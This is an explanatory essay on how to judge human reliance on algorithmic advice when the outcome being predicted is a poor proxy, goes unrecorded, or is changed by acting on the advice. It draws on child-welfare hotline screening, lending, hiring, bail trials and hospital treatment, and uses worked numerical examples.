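In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening decisions*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), who worked on the tool, give two reasons for predicting placement outside the home. Placement is a recorded event that they consider a good proxy for severe maltreatment, and hotline staff do not decide it. If staff controlled the outcome being predicted, the tool's advice could lead them to bring that outcome about, which would make the prediction seem correct.

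But placement is much rarer than the risks that can justify an investigation. Of the children whom the county investigated between April 2010 and May 2016, before it had the tool, 13% entered placement within two years. If placement determines whether an investigation was correct, the county was wrong to investigate the other 87%. Even among investigated children who received the top score of 20 from a close copy of the original model, only about half of Black children and 30% of white children later entered placement. Some of the investigations that didn't lead to placement were probably unnecessary. In others, a caseworker may have found a child at risk and arranged help that kept the family together. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that an investigation can be justified even if the child never enters placement.

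### What call screeners said they were judging

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine of the county's call screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

Screeners and supervisors said they looked for immediate danger to the child. One screener found that the risk of removal within two years often had very little to do with that danger. Another pointed out that the county's involvement was bound to raise the risk of removal, because only the county could remove a child. Staff also cared about the details of the allegation, which the tool used only as broad categories such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict". A few were willing to consider longer-term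 risk but didn't know how they were supposed to combine it with their own judgment.

The designers chose the two-year period to make up for this focus on the present. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a review of cases that had ended in critical incidents. In many of them, staff had dismissed several earlier calls about the family. Each dismissal was defensible, but the full history suggested that the county should have stepped in. A screener who considers only today's allegation could easily repeat that mistake. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) also defines the screener's task more broadly than most of the staff did, as judging the likelihood of immediate danger or long-term neglect.

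The screeners' own goal is therefore not automatically the right standard for judging them. They favor immediate safety and their managers favor placement, so an evaluator who scores the screeners on only one of these takes a side in that dispute.

Staff's actions can also be a poor guide to what they think. An internal analytics team discussed override rates at monthly meetings, and some staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they occasionally followed a high score against their own judgment so that nobody could accuse them of not using the tool. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from dismissing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it". In a two-step experiment, this switch would count as evidence that the advice had persuaded the screener,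 and as correct AI reliance if the child later entered foster care.

### One override, two yardsticks

In one case Kawakami and colleagues describe, the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit and produced a low score. Staff decided to investigate anyway.

Suppose a caseworker then visits, the relative moves out and the child stays safely at home for the next two years. The records will show no placement, so an evaluator who uses placement as the answer key will conclude that the low score was right and count the override as under-reliance. But the staff were trying to find out whether the child was in danger that week, and sending someone to check was reasonable given what the caller had told them.

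The staff overrode the tool partly because they knew something that was missing from its data. Adding that fact would not have changed the override's grade, however. If the data had included the relative and the tool had produced a high score, the evaluator would have counted that score as an error too, because the child never entered placement.

An override can also look wrong in the opposite direction. One supervisor described truancy reports in which a teenager got a high score because of the family's history with other public services, although missing school did not put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk. If staff dismiss such a report and the teenager enters foster care 18 months later, the dismissal counts as over-confidence in their own judgment. But staff may have been right that the teenager was in no danger when the call came in.

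### Scoring staff on the tool's own target

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made using the tool between 2016 and 2018 to a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. In April 2022 the county told the researchers about errors in the data and gave them a new dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats all the calculations with the new data.

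In the new data, the automatic policy, which the county never adopted, would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. Before the county introduced the tool, staff investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. Staff therefore seem to have done more to keep the tool from widening the gap than to narrow it. A smaller gap doesn't show that particular overrides were right, because investigation rates don't show which children were in danger.

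Rittenhouse's study, which a journal accepted in May 2026, instead estimates how the county's introduction of the tool affected racial disparities. According to the study, the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in both screening decisions and removals from home. This is compatible with the finding that staff using the tool produced smaller disparities than the tool alone would have.

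The results on accuracy are less stable. When Cheng and colleagues scored decisions against the outcomes that the tool predicts, the automatic policy was right for 51.0% of children and staff using the tool were right for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the policy and 50.4% for staff. A manager might have told staff to override the tool less often after reading the first result, but to carry on after reading the second. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that neither result shows whether staff or the policy is more accurate. They add that staff were not trying to predict the tool's targets, and compare scoring them this way to judging players on "a game they are not actually playing".

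### Imagining a perfect prediction of placement

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which an oracle can tell you with perfect accuracy whether each child will enter foster care. Any concerns about the tool that you would still have about the oracle must be about something other than errors in prediction.

The test helps to sort the reasons that Allegheny staff gave for doubting a score.

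| What staff noticed | What a perfect prediction of placement would change |
|---|---|
| A score fell from 14 to 7 on a second run, with no apparent change in the data | The concern disappears, because an oracle's answer would not vary at random |
| A high score seemed to come from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child | The concern mostly disappears, because the oracle would not mistake his record for a risk of placement |
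| A child had a low score while a relative who might be dangerous was visiting | The concern remains, because the child could be in danger now and never enter placement |
| A truant teenager had a high score but was in no apparent danger | The concern remains for a screener who judges present danger, though a manager could argue that a likely placement is reason enough to investigate |

Chouldechova and colleagues list four concerns that could remain even if foster care placement were predicted perfectly. Placement may be a better proxy for maltreatment in some racial groups than in others, because rates of reporting and investigation differ (the mismeasured goal). The decision may also involve goals unrelated to placement (the missing goal). Finally, a perfect prediction would not explain why a child will enter foster care, or whether any help could prevent it.

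An unsuitable answer key would distort a reliance score more if the predictions were perfect. In an invented group of 1,000 reported children, 200 are at serious risk. Sixty of those 200 will enter foster care, and none of the other 800 will. The oracle, which predicts foster care perfectly, recommends investigating only the 60. A good screener recommends investigating 150 of the 200 children at risk, including all 60, and nobody else.

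The screener and the oracle disagree about 90 children, and the screener sticks with the original answer each time. If placement is the answer key, the oracle is right about all 90, so the screener's RAIR is 0 out of 90, or 0%. If serious risk is the answer key instead, the same 90 decisions by the screener are all correct, and RSR is 90 out of 90, or 100%. In each case the other ratio has no cases to count.

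In this example, placement has perfect precision as a measure of risk, because every child who enters foster care was at risk. But its recall is only 30%, because only 60 of the 200 children at risk were placed. Improving the tool's predictions of placement would not help identify the other 140. The tool's published accuracy would rise, and managers would seem to have a stronger reason to discourage the overrides that found 90 of those 140 children.

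### Can an unrecorded goal excuse any override?

This defence can also be used for overrides that don't deserve it. A screener who overrides the tool simply because they dislike it can claim to have been thinking about the child's immediate safety, and nobody can disprove the claim if immediate safety isn't recorded. One of the staff Kawakami and colleagues interviewed said they hated the tool and didn't think it should have any role, and others said they never changed a decision because of it.

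Differences between staff are another reason for doubt. Early data from the county showed that supervisors overrode nearly one in four mandatory investigations, and some did so more often than others. Lingwei Cheng and Alex Chouldechova, in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that senior workers at a child-abuse hotline were far more likely to choose an investigation, even after statistical controls. Such large differences between people who handle similar calls would be surprising if every decision served the same unrecorded goal. They could still have a good explanation, such as experienced workers recognising danger that newer colleagues miss.

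Other evidence suggests that staff were not averse to the tool in general. All four supervisors and some of the screeners said they used the score when they were unsure about a report, and an earlier analysis found that staff were good at overriding erroneous scores. But people who use advice selectively can still discount it without good reason in some kinds of case, so an evaluator needs a way to test the reasons for particular overrides.

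Some unrecorded goals deserve more credit than others. One supervisor dismissed a report with a mid-range score of 13 partly to avoid adding to caseworkers' workloads. An agency might accept that reason, since caseworkers with too many families may miss danger elsewhere, or it might decide that workload should never affect the decision. The agency needs to state its position before anyone evaluates the override.

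#### Checking overrides against several outcomes

If a screener claims to have been protecting children from immediate danger, an evaluator should be able to test that claim. Suppose two screeners each send 50 children with low scores for investigation, and the county also investigates 50 low-scoring children chosen at random. The numbers below are invented.

| What happened to the children | Screener A's 50 | Screener B's 50 | Random 50 |
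|---|---|---|---|
| Entered foster care within two years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Caseworker found a danger that needed action at the first visit | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Hospital treated an injury within six months of the call | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The two screeners look identical when judged by placement. The other outcomes suggest that screener A found children in danger and screener B did no better than chance, so B can't justify the overrides on grounds of immediate safety. This doesn't prove that B is averse to the algorithm, because B may be trying to spot danger and doing it badly.

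*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) sets out a related check for algorithms, for cases where nobody can observe the target outcome but several reasonable proxies are available. According to the paper, an evaluation based on one proxy can depend heavily on which one the evaluator picks. The check also includes an "impermissible" proxy, something the algorithm should not be predicting, such as race or gender. The same idea could apply to overrides. If B's decisions followed families' race more closely than they followed any measure of danger, the appeal to safety would look much weaker.

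Evaluators should choose the outcomes before looking at the results. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false match, at least one has a 64% chance of appearing to support the screener. Each additional outcome is also only a proxy. A caseworker who has read the screener's notes may look harder for the danger they describe, and a hospital record misses injuries that nobody treated. Several flawed measures are still more informative than one if they don't all have the same flaw.

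#### Using cases on which experts agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues look for kinds of case that experts consistently decide the same way. If a group of screeners all investigate a certain kind of report despite its low risk of placement, they may know something about danger that the placement records leave out. Their agreement is more convincing than one screener's explanation of one override.

Agencies usually record only one screener's decision about each call, so De-Arteaga and colleagues had to estimate agreement indirectly. They first trained a model to predict screeners' decisions. Where the model was very confident, they used influence functions to estimate how much each screener's past decisions affected the prediction. They counted the prediction as agreement if it drew on the decisions of many screeners rather than one or two.

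The final step is to train a new adviser on the experts' decisions where the experts seem to agree and on the recorded outcome everywhere else. In child-protection hotline data, De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that call workers treated as high risk but models trained to predict placement did not. The new method was significantly more precise on these cases. This supports the view that when workers disagree with a placement score, they are at least sometimes acting on a shared judgment about risk.

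The method fails when experts agree for a bad reason. If most screeners wrongly believe that a certain kind of family is dangerous, the new adviser will learn that belief as if it were expertise. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't rule this out unless one assumes that the experts were trying to predict the recorded outcome, and the method is used because that assumption is doubtful. They suggest comparing how often the adviser flags different demographic groups. A large difference would be a warning, but it could also reflect a real difference in need.

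Staff could also agree because they share a dislike of the tool. Kawakami and colleagues found that Allegheny staff sat close together, discussed puzzling scores and influenced each other's views of the tool, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately. Decisions made before the tool was introduced in August 2016 would be a better test. If staff were already investigating the same kinds of report then, dislike of the tool could not explain why, although prejudice could still have affected those decisions.

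#### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Few of the experiments that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed examined problems with the adviser's target. Later studies have tested other aspects of algorithmic advisers. *Better Together?* (2025), for example, is a field experiment on how access to a risk score affected child-protection decisions.

To separate justified doubt about the target from dislike of algorithms, researchers would have to vary what the advice is said to be about independently of who is said to have given it. They could ask participants to decide which children need a visit this week, then show everyone the same recommendations. Half would read that the advice was about immediate danger, and half that it was about removal within two years. Within each half, some would be told that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from an experienced colleague.

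If participants overrode the two-year advice more often than the advice about immediate danger, whether it was attributed to the algorithm or to the colleague, they would be responding to the target. If they overrode the algorithm more often than the colleague even when both were described as judging immediate danger, that would point to algorithm aversion. Both effects could appear at once, and the researchers could measure the size of each. They would need to write the cases themselves so that they knew which children were in danger and which would later be removed. They would also have to recruit working screeners to learn much about Allegheny.

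## When the decision hides the outcome

A lender that wants its loans repaid has little of Allegheny's trouble with proxies, because repayment is close to its goal and its accounts record repayment precisely. But those accounts cover only the people who got a loan, so nobody knows whether the applicants the lender rejected would have repaid.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Let D = 1 if a lender approves a loan and D = 0 if it declines. Let Y(1) = 1 if the applicant would default on a loan and Y(1) = 0 if they would repay it. Every applicant has a value of Y(1), including those who are declined, but the records contain it only when D = 1. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, points out that the same gap appears in bail decisions and in hiring, where an employer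 learns how well a candidate does the job only if it hires them.

When a loan officer has an algorithm's advice, half of the possible combinations leave no outcome.

| Adviser recommends | Officer decides | Outcome on record |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Repaid or defaulted |
| Approve | Decline | None |
| Decline | Approve | Repaid or defaulted |
| Decline | Decline | None |

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing this problem as a graduate student advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. He could check the cases where the algorithm was stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had made those loans. He could not check the cases where it would have lent and they had refused. The company's records would therefore show a default when an officer wrongly overrode a recommendation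 to decline, but would have no outcome to show that an officer had wrongly overridden a recommendation to approve.

Other fields faced related problems much earlier. Credit analysts use the term "reject inference" for methods of estimating how declined applicants would have repaid. Personnel psychologists call it "range restriction" when an employer hires only people with high scores on an aptitude test and so can compare scores with job performance only among them. This usually makes the test look less useful than it is.

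Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Suppose a scan detects 80 of 100 cancers. If every patient with a positive scan has a biopsy but only one in ten of the others does, the biopsies will confirm the 80 detected cancers but find only two of the 20 that the scan missed. The scan will seem to detect 80 of 82 cancers, or 98%, when it really detects 80%.

Some medical records count untested patients as healthy, a problem Chang and Wiens (2024) study in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. If a model flags 100 patients and the doctor tests only 60 of them, the records will show the other 40 as healthy. A reliance score based on those records would count all 40 as correct rejections by the doctor, even if 10 of them were ill. Chang and Wiens replace the assumed "healthy" labels with probabilities estimated from patients who were tested. Their method assumes that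 the recorded information is enough to predict illness, and it cannot reliably estimate illness in kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

### Two hundred applicants

Suppose an algorithm advises a lender to decline 200 applicants. The loan officer approves 50 of them anyway, and 10 of the 50 default. The other 150 never get a loan.

The default rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 5% (10 defaults), if all 150 would have repaid, to 80% (160 defaults), if all 150 would have defaulted. Suppose the lender charges enough interest to make money on any group in which fewer than 25% default. Following the advice would then have meant turning away a lot of profitable business if the rate was 5%, but would have prevented heavy losses if it was 80%. The records are consistent with both rates, so the lender cannot tell whether declining all 200 would have been better than lending to them all.

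More data of the same kind would not narrow the range. If the algorithm had flagged 20,000 applicants and the officer had approved the same proportion with the same results, the range would still run from 5% to 80%, because its width of 75 percentage points is the share of applicants whom the officer declined.

The reliance ratios become just as uncertain. Suppose the officer had written down a first opinion of each application before seeing the advice, and had wanted to approve 90 of the 200. After seeing the advice, the officer approved 50 of those 90 and declined the other 40. The ratios leave out the remaining 110 applications, which the officer had wanted to decline from the start.

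| | If the 40 would all have repaid | If the 40 would all have defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct self-reliance | 40 | 40 |
| Over-reliance | 40 | 0 |
| Correct AI reliance | 0 | 40 |
| Under-reliance | 10 | 10 |
| RSR | 50% | 100% |
| RAIR | 0% | 80% |

The records hold no outcome for any of the 40 switches, so the officer may have given up 40 good loans because of bad advice or may have taken good advice all 40 times.

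### Why the approved applicants are a poor guide

Of the 50 loans with known outcomes, ten defaulted. That is 20%, which is below the 25% the lender can afford. If the officer had chosen the 50 borrowers at random, it would be reasonable to conclude that the algorithm is too strict.

But the officer probably had reasons for choosing them. Suppose 60 of the 200 applicants had just started a steady job, which the application form didn't ask about but the officer learned in conversation. Of those 60, 20% would default, compared with 60% of the other 140. If the officer approved 50 of the people with new jobs, we would expect ten defaults. Across all 200 applicants, 96 would default, or 48%. The officer's overrides were profitable because the officer was selective. An evaluator who assumed a 20% default rate for the whole group would advise the lender to ignore the algorithm and lend to everyone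 in it, and the lender would lose money.

Adjusting for age, income and credit history would not solve this, because the applicants with new jobs look like the others in the records. The adjustment works only if nothing relevant outside the records influenced the officer's choice. Statisticians call this assumption selection on observables, or say that the outcomes are missing at random.

The error can also go the other way. An officer who is easily impressed by confident talkers might approve riskier people than the ones they decline. An evaluator can't tell which way to correct the 20% without knowing how good the officer's private judgment is, which is much of what the evaluation was meant to measure.

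### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues made progress without knowing what the decision-makers saw. Their method, contraction, uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others and so reveal more outcomes.

In a hypothetical example, two judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, and 90 of them miss their court date. The strict judge releases 800, and 72 of them miss it. An evaluator uses an algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, then removes the riskiest 100, as if the court had jailed them. If 30 of those 100 missed court, then 60 of the remaining 800 did. At the same release rate as the strict judge, the algorithm's choices would have led to 60 missed court dates instead of 72, and every outcome needed for this comparison is on record.

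Holding the release rate fixed matters because a judge who jailed everyone would have no missed court dates. D'Amour explains that Lakkaraju and colleagues compare decision-makers on two quantities they expect to trade off: the share of people accepted, and the share of the whole population who are accepted and then fail.

The main assumption is that the judges receive similar defendants, which random assignment makes plausible. Even then, the method cannot test whether the algorithm would have been right to release anyone the lenient judge jailed. It can also make the algorithm look better than it is, because the algorithm's total of 60 benefits from the lenient judge's decisions to jail 100 people. Those decisions may have relied on something that wasn't in the files. Because the method compares two sets of 800 releases, it does not show which of the strict judge's decisions were mistakes.

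In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions this way. Mullainathan, one of the study's economists, has since summarised its finding as evidence that judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. If so, a court could jail the same number of people and have fewer failures by choosing differently. The 2017 working paper reports similar results in a national dataset.

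For that paper, Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict what judges would decide, instead of what defendants would do. They concluded that a key problem was that judges respond to "noise" as if it were signal. In the loan example, the officer's private information improved the decisions, but a judge's extra information could lead to worse decisions if, for instance, the judge reads too much into how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. Some apparent mistakes may also reflect goals other than preventing failures.

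### Narrowing the range with assumptions

An evaluator who has no lenient colleague to compare with can still narrow the 5% to 80% range by making a limited assumption about the missing outcomes. Ashesh Rambachan and co-authors developed a general framework for this. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026), the framework bounds an algorithm's performance under various restrictions on how the decision-maker selected cases, even when unrecorded information influenced the selection.

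In the loan example, the evaluator might assume that the officer chose no worse than at random, but not extraordinarily well. Suppose the declined applicants would have defaulted at one to three times the rate of the approved ones, or 20% to 60%. There would then be 30 to 90 unseen defaults, and the default rate for the whole group would be 20% to 50%.

This range is much narrower than before, but it still includes the lender's limit of 25%. To conclude that declining everyone would have been better than approving everyone, the evaluator would have to believe that the declined applicants were at least a third more likely to default than the approved ones. The records alone cannot show whether the difference was that large, but a manager who knows the loan officers can judge whether it is believable.

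Another option is to assume that experts are right when they agree, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with child-protection calls. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), an earlier version of the method, uses this assumption to fill in missing labels. If nearly every loan officer would decline 100 of the 150 applicants, the evaluator could count those 100 as defaults. The default rate for the whole group would then lie between 55% and 80%, and the algorithm's advice would look right. But the added certainty comes entirely from assuming that the officers' agreement reflects skill, which was also the method's weak point in child protection.

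#### Comparing algorithms when outcomes are missing

We can sometimes show that one algorithm is better than another without knowing how good either is. Suppose two algorithms give the same advice about every applicant the officer declined and differ only about applicants the officer approved. The missing outcomes, those of the declined applicants, affect both algorithms equally, so the recorded outcomes are enough to choose between them.

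Liu and colleagues study a harder version of this comparison, which involves two groups of people and considers fairness as well as accuracy. Each algorithm has an error rate for each group and a gap between the groups, such as the difference in the share of each that gets a loan. An algorithm is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no other algorithm does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. Whether a better alternative exists also matters in United States law, under which an employer may have to abandon a hiring procedure if an alternative would serve its legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

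Missing outcomes make the frontier hard to locate, because filling them in differently changes the error rates of the current algorithm and all its alternatives. Liu and colleagues therefore judge every algorithm against the same set of filled-in outcomes, and ask whether any possible set would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be. This result needs no assumption about how the decision-maker chose, but it applies only to particular measures of accuracy and fairness. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its applications to real data are still to come.

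A replacement with better overall results could still give worse advice about some individuals. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that models with similar overall performance often differ markedly in their predictions for individual cases. Staff who know that an algorithm is off the frontier have a reason to be wary of it, but they still don't know which of its recommendations to reject.

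### Choosing uncertain cases on purpose

The lender could also collect the missing outcomes. If it approved 50 of the 200 applicants at random and ten of them defaulted, the default rate for the whole group would probably be between about 10% and 30%. The numbers of loans and defaults are the same as before, but they are much more informative because the lender picked the borrowers at random instead of letting the officer choose.

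When a lender approves a random sample of applicants, some loans go to people it already knows a lot about. The lender could instead favour people whose prospects are uncertain. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this idea on past applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm knew whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer only if it had interviewed that person.

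They built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. The conventional one picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, while the exploring one picked those with the highest plausible chance. If two applicants have a predicted chance of 20%, but the plausible range is 18% to 22% for one and 8% to 32% for the other, the exploring algorithm picks the second. Both algorithms updated their predictions as results came in.

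| Who chooses the interviewees | Estimated share later hired | Share who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring algorithm's choices led to fewer hires than the conventional algorithm's, but it still did far better than the recruiters. It also selected many more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews, although it was not programmed to increase diversity. The firm had less past data on these groups, so the algorithm's estimates for them were less certain.

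These results come from a simulation, and the algorithms could only learn about people the firm had interviewed, so Li and colleagues faced the selective labels problem themselves. To estimate the hiring rates in the table, they gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled people the firm rarely interviewed. If the firm interviews one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each one it interviews counts as ten. This assumes that recruiters did not act on relevant information outside the data. That is more believable here than in lending or bail, because the recruiters saw largely the same résumé information as the algorithms and did not meet the applicants before deciding whom to interview.

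Li and colleagues could also test that assumption, because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were stricter than others. If strict recruiters were good at spotting talent that the data didn't capture, the applicants they selected should have done better later. Those applicants did no better than the ones selected by lenient recruiters. However, the outcome measured, being hired, depends on the firm's own later judgment, which may be mistaken. Job ratings and promotions, available for only a small subset of workers, pointed in the same direction.

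Wei shows why a lender can benefit from being lenient at first. In his simplified model, all applicants look alike, and the lender doesn't know what share of them will repay. Suppose it needs 80% to repay, and seven of the first ten do. If it stops lending, it will never find out whether the low repayment rate was just bad luck. Accepting another applicant may lose money today but could reveal that the group is worth lending to for years. Wei proves that the best policy starts lenient and becomes stricter as evidence builds up. A lender that cares as much about the distant future as about the present should never reduce the chance of acceptance to zero.

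Exploration requires an organisation to accept some people it would otherwise reject, and to live with the consequences. An unsuccessful interview takes up an hour or so of an employer's time. A court would find it much harder to defend releasing defendants to learn whether they commit crimes.

### Randomising whether judges see a score

Courts can run a different experiment in which judges still make every decision and chance determines only whether they see the algorithm's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. Cash bail doesn't always mean jail, because some people pay it and go free.

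The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and eight or nine facts about criminal history to score three risks: missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The analysis covers interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as correct if the person would behave well after release on one, and cash bail as correct if the person would not. Nobody observes how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The total error rate therefore can't be calculated for either group, but the difference between the two groups' rates can.

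#### How the comparison works

The following numbers are invented. Judges without the score give signature bonds to 700 of 1,000 people, and 140 of those 700 miss court. Judges with the score also give signature bonds to 700 of 1,000 people, but only 110 miss court. The judges with the score made 30 fewer wrong releases.

They have also set unnecessary cash bail 30 fewer times. The cases were divided at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If 30 more of those people received one, 30 fewer had to post cash bail. Seeing the score therefore prevented 60 errors per 1,000 cases, however many of the people given cash bail would have behaved well.

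The two kinds of error may not be equally bad. If an unnecessary cash bail is ℓ times as costly as a wrong release, the effect of showing the score is:

Change in cost = change in wrong releases − ℓ × change in correct releases

This requires that the score affect what people do only through the judge's decision. A judge who told someone "the computer thinks you'll run" could break that condition. Seeing the score in one case also must not change how the judge handles the next, which is a real possibility if judges learn from it. The researchers looked only at first arrests to reduce this risk.

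#### What the trial found

Showing judges the PSA score reduced how often they disagreed with its recommendation from 30% of cases to 24%, but did not significantly change their error rate for any of the three risks. An evaluator who measured only agreement might have called the tool a success.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, similarly finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

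The trial had no group in which the PSA alone determined bail, so the PSA's performance can only be bounded. In the group without the score, the judges' decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations for 284 of 943 people. In 195 of those cases the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the outcome was observable. In the other 89 the judge set cash bail and the PSA recommended release. The PSA could have been right about anywhere from none to all of those 89 people, depending on how they would have behaved if released. Data from this group alone therefore leave a range about 19 percentage points wide for the difference between the judges' error rate and the PSA's.

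The second group of judges narrows the range. Among people whom the PSA would release, the share who would behave well should be the same in both groups. If one group of judges released more such people and saw them behave well, the minimum for that share rises in both groups. D'Amour points out that this gives tighter bounds than the method Lakkaraju and colleagues had suggested, which compares the algorithm only with the most lenient decision-maker.

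The bounds were narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have set unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judges did, particularly for non-white people. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher for new violent crime. The paper's introduction also reports a significant difference for missed court dates, but its detailed results do not. The PSA was not clearly better at avoiding wrong releases.

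The Dane County result is compatible with the finding of Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm could improve on judges, because the two studies tested different algorithms and made different comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues compared choices at the same release rate, but in Dane County the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of people in the group without the score, while judges set it for 25%. A stricter rule will usually produce more unnecessary cash bail, even if it ranks people by risk just as well. The Dane County result therefore counts against following the PSA's recommendations as they stood, but it does not show that judges are better at telling who is risky.

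Which system is preferable also depends on ℓ, how bad an unnecessary cash bail is relative to a wrong release. The evidence favoured judges over the PSA alone when ℓ was at least 0.35 for new violent crime and at least 1.63 for missed court dates. At lower values the answer was unclear. The evidence didn't favour the PSA alone at any value the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was harsher than the judges and made more errors overall. They tested only one prompt on an old model, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do. But the test shows that researchers can use data from a single trial to evaluate an algorithm that no judge in the trial saw.

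#### When a judge should follow the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same data to look for a rule about when judges should follow the PSA. Because so many outcomes were missing, they would have judges follow its recommendation only in the kinds of case where doing so would reduce errors even if the missing outcomes were as unfavourable to the PSA as possible.

For new crimes, the resulting rule was that judges should follow the PSA only when the risks of missing court and of a new crime were both relatively high and the PSA also flagged a risk of violence. Otherwise, they should use their own judgment. This rule lowered the worst-case error rate by only 0.4 percentage points compared with never following the PSA.

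This standard favors the judge whenever the data are unclear. Someone who trusted the PSA more could reverse it and let judges override a recommendation only when the override would be better in the worst case. The same records could then support following the score in many of the cases where Ben-Michael and colleagues advise against it. Before a court can call a judge's reliance appropriate, it has to choose between these standards, which means deciding who bears the burden of proof when the outcome is missing.

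Under both standards, the verdict on cash bail also depends only on what the person would have done on a signature bond. The standards leave out whether cash bail would have changed the person's behaviour, even though requiring it does no good if the person would miss court either way.

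## When acting on the advice changes the outcome

Unlike a lender that turns applicants away, a hospital that treats patients after an algorithm's warning can record an outcome for every patient. But a treated patient's outcome doesn't show whether the warning was right, because the warning was about what would happen without treatment.

Researchers describe this problem using potential outcomes, the results a case would have with and without an action. Let D = 1 if the doctor treats the patient and D = 0 if not. Let Y(0) = 1 if the patient would deteriorate without treatment, and Y(1) = 1 if the patient would deteriorate with it. The recorded outcome is then:

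Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0)

The records hold only one of the two potential outcomes for each patient. For a treated patient, the missing one is Y(0), the outcome without treatment, which the algorithm was meant to predict.

### How successful treatment makes a correct warning look wrong

Suppose an algorithm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and treatment halves the risk, so 20 deteriorate. The algorithm's recorded precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, is therefore 20%. It would have been 40% if nobody had acted on the warnings.

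If treatment never harms anyone, the 100 patients divide as follows.

| Without treatment | With treatment | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate | Stays well | 20 |
| Would deteriorate | Deteriorates | 20 |
| Would stay well | Stays well | 60 |

The records show that 80 patients stayed well, but not which 20 treatment saved and which 60 never needed it. All 80 warnings therefore look like false alarms, and the only warnings that look correct are those for the 20 patients whom treatment didn't help.

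The example also shows that advice can be "right" in two senses. The warning correctly predicted what would happen without treatment for 40 patients, but as a recommendation to treat, it benefited only 20. An evaluator has to decide whether to score the warning as a prediction or as a recommendation.

Suppose the evaluator scores the prediction, and a doctor who had planned to treat none of the 100 patients decides to treat 50 of them after seeing the warnings. The doctor chooses well, because 30 of those 50 would have deteriorated without treatment, compared with 10 of the 50 left untreated.

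| | Scored against what would happen untreated | Scored against the records, if treatment halves the risk | Scored against the records, if treatment always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AI reliance | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Over-reliance | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Under-reliance | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct self-reliance | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| RAIR | 75% | 60% | 0% |
| RSR | 67% | 53% | 44% |

A more effective treatment makes this doctor's judgment look worse. The doctor's ratios add up to 142% when scored against the untreated outcomes, but to only 44% when scored against the outcomes recorded after a treatment that always works. Someone who switched indiscriminately would have ratios that add up to about 100%.

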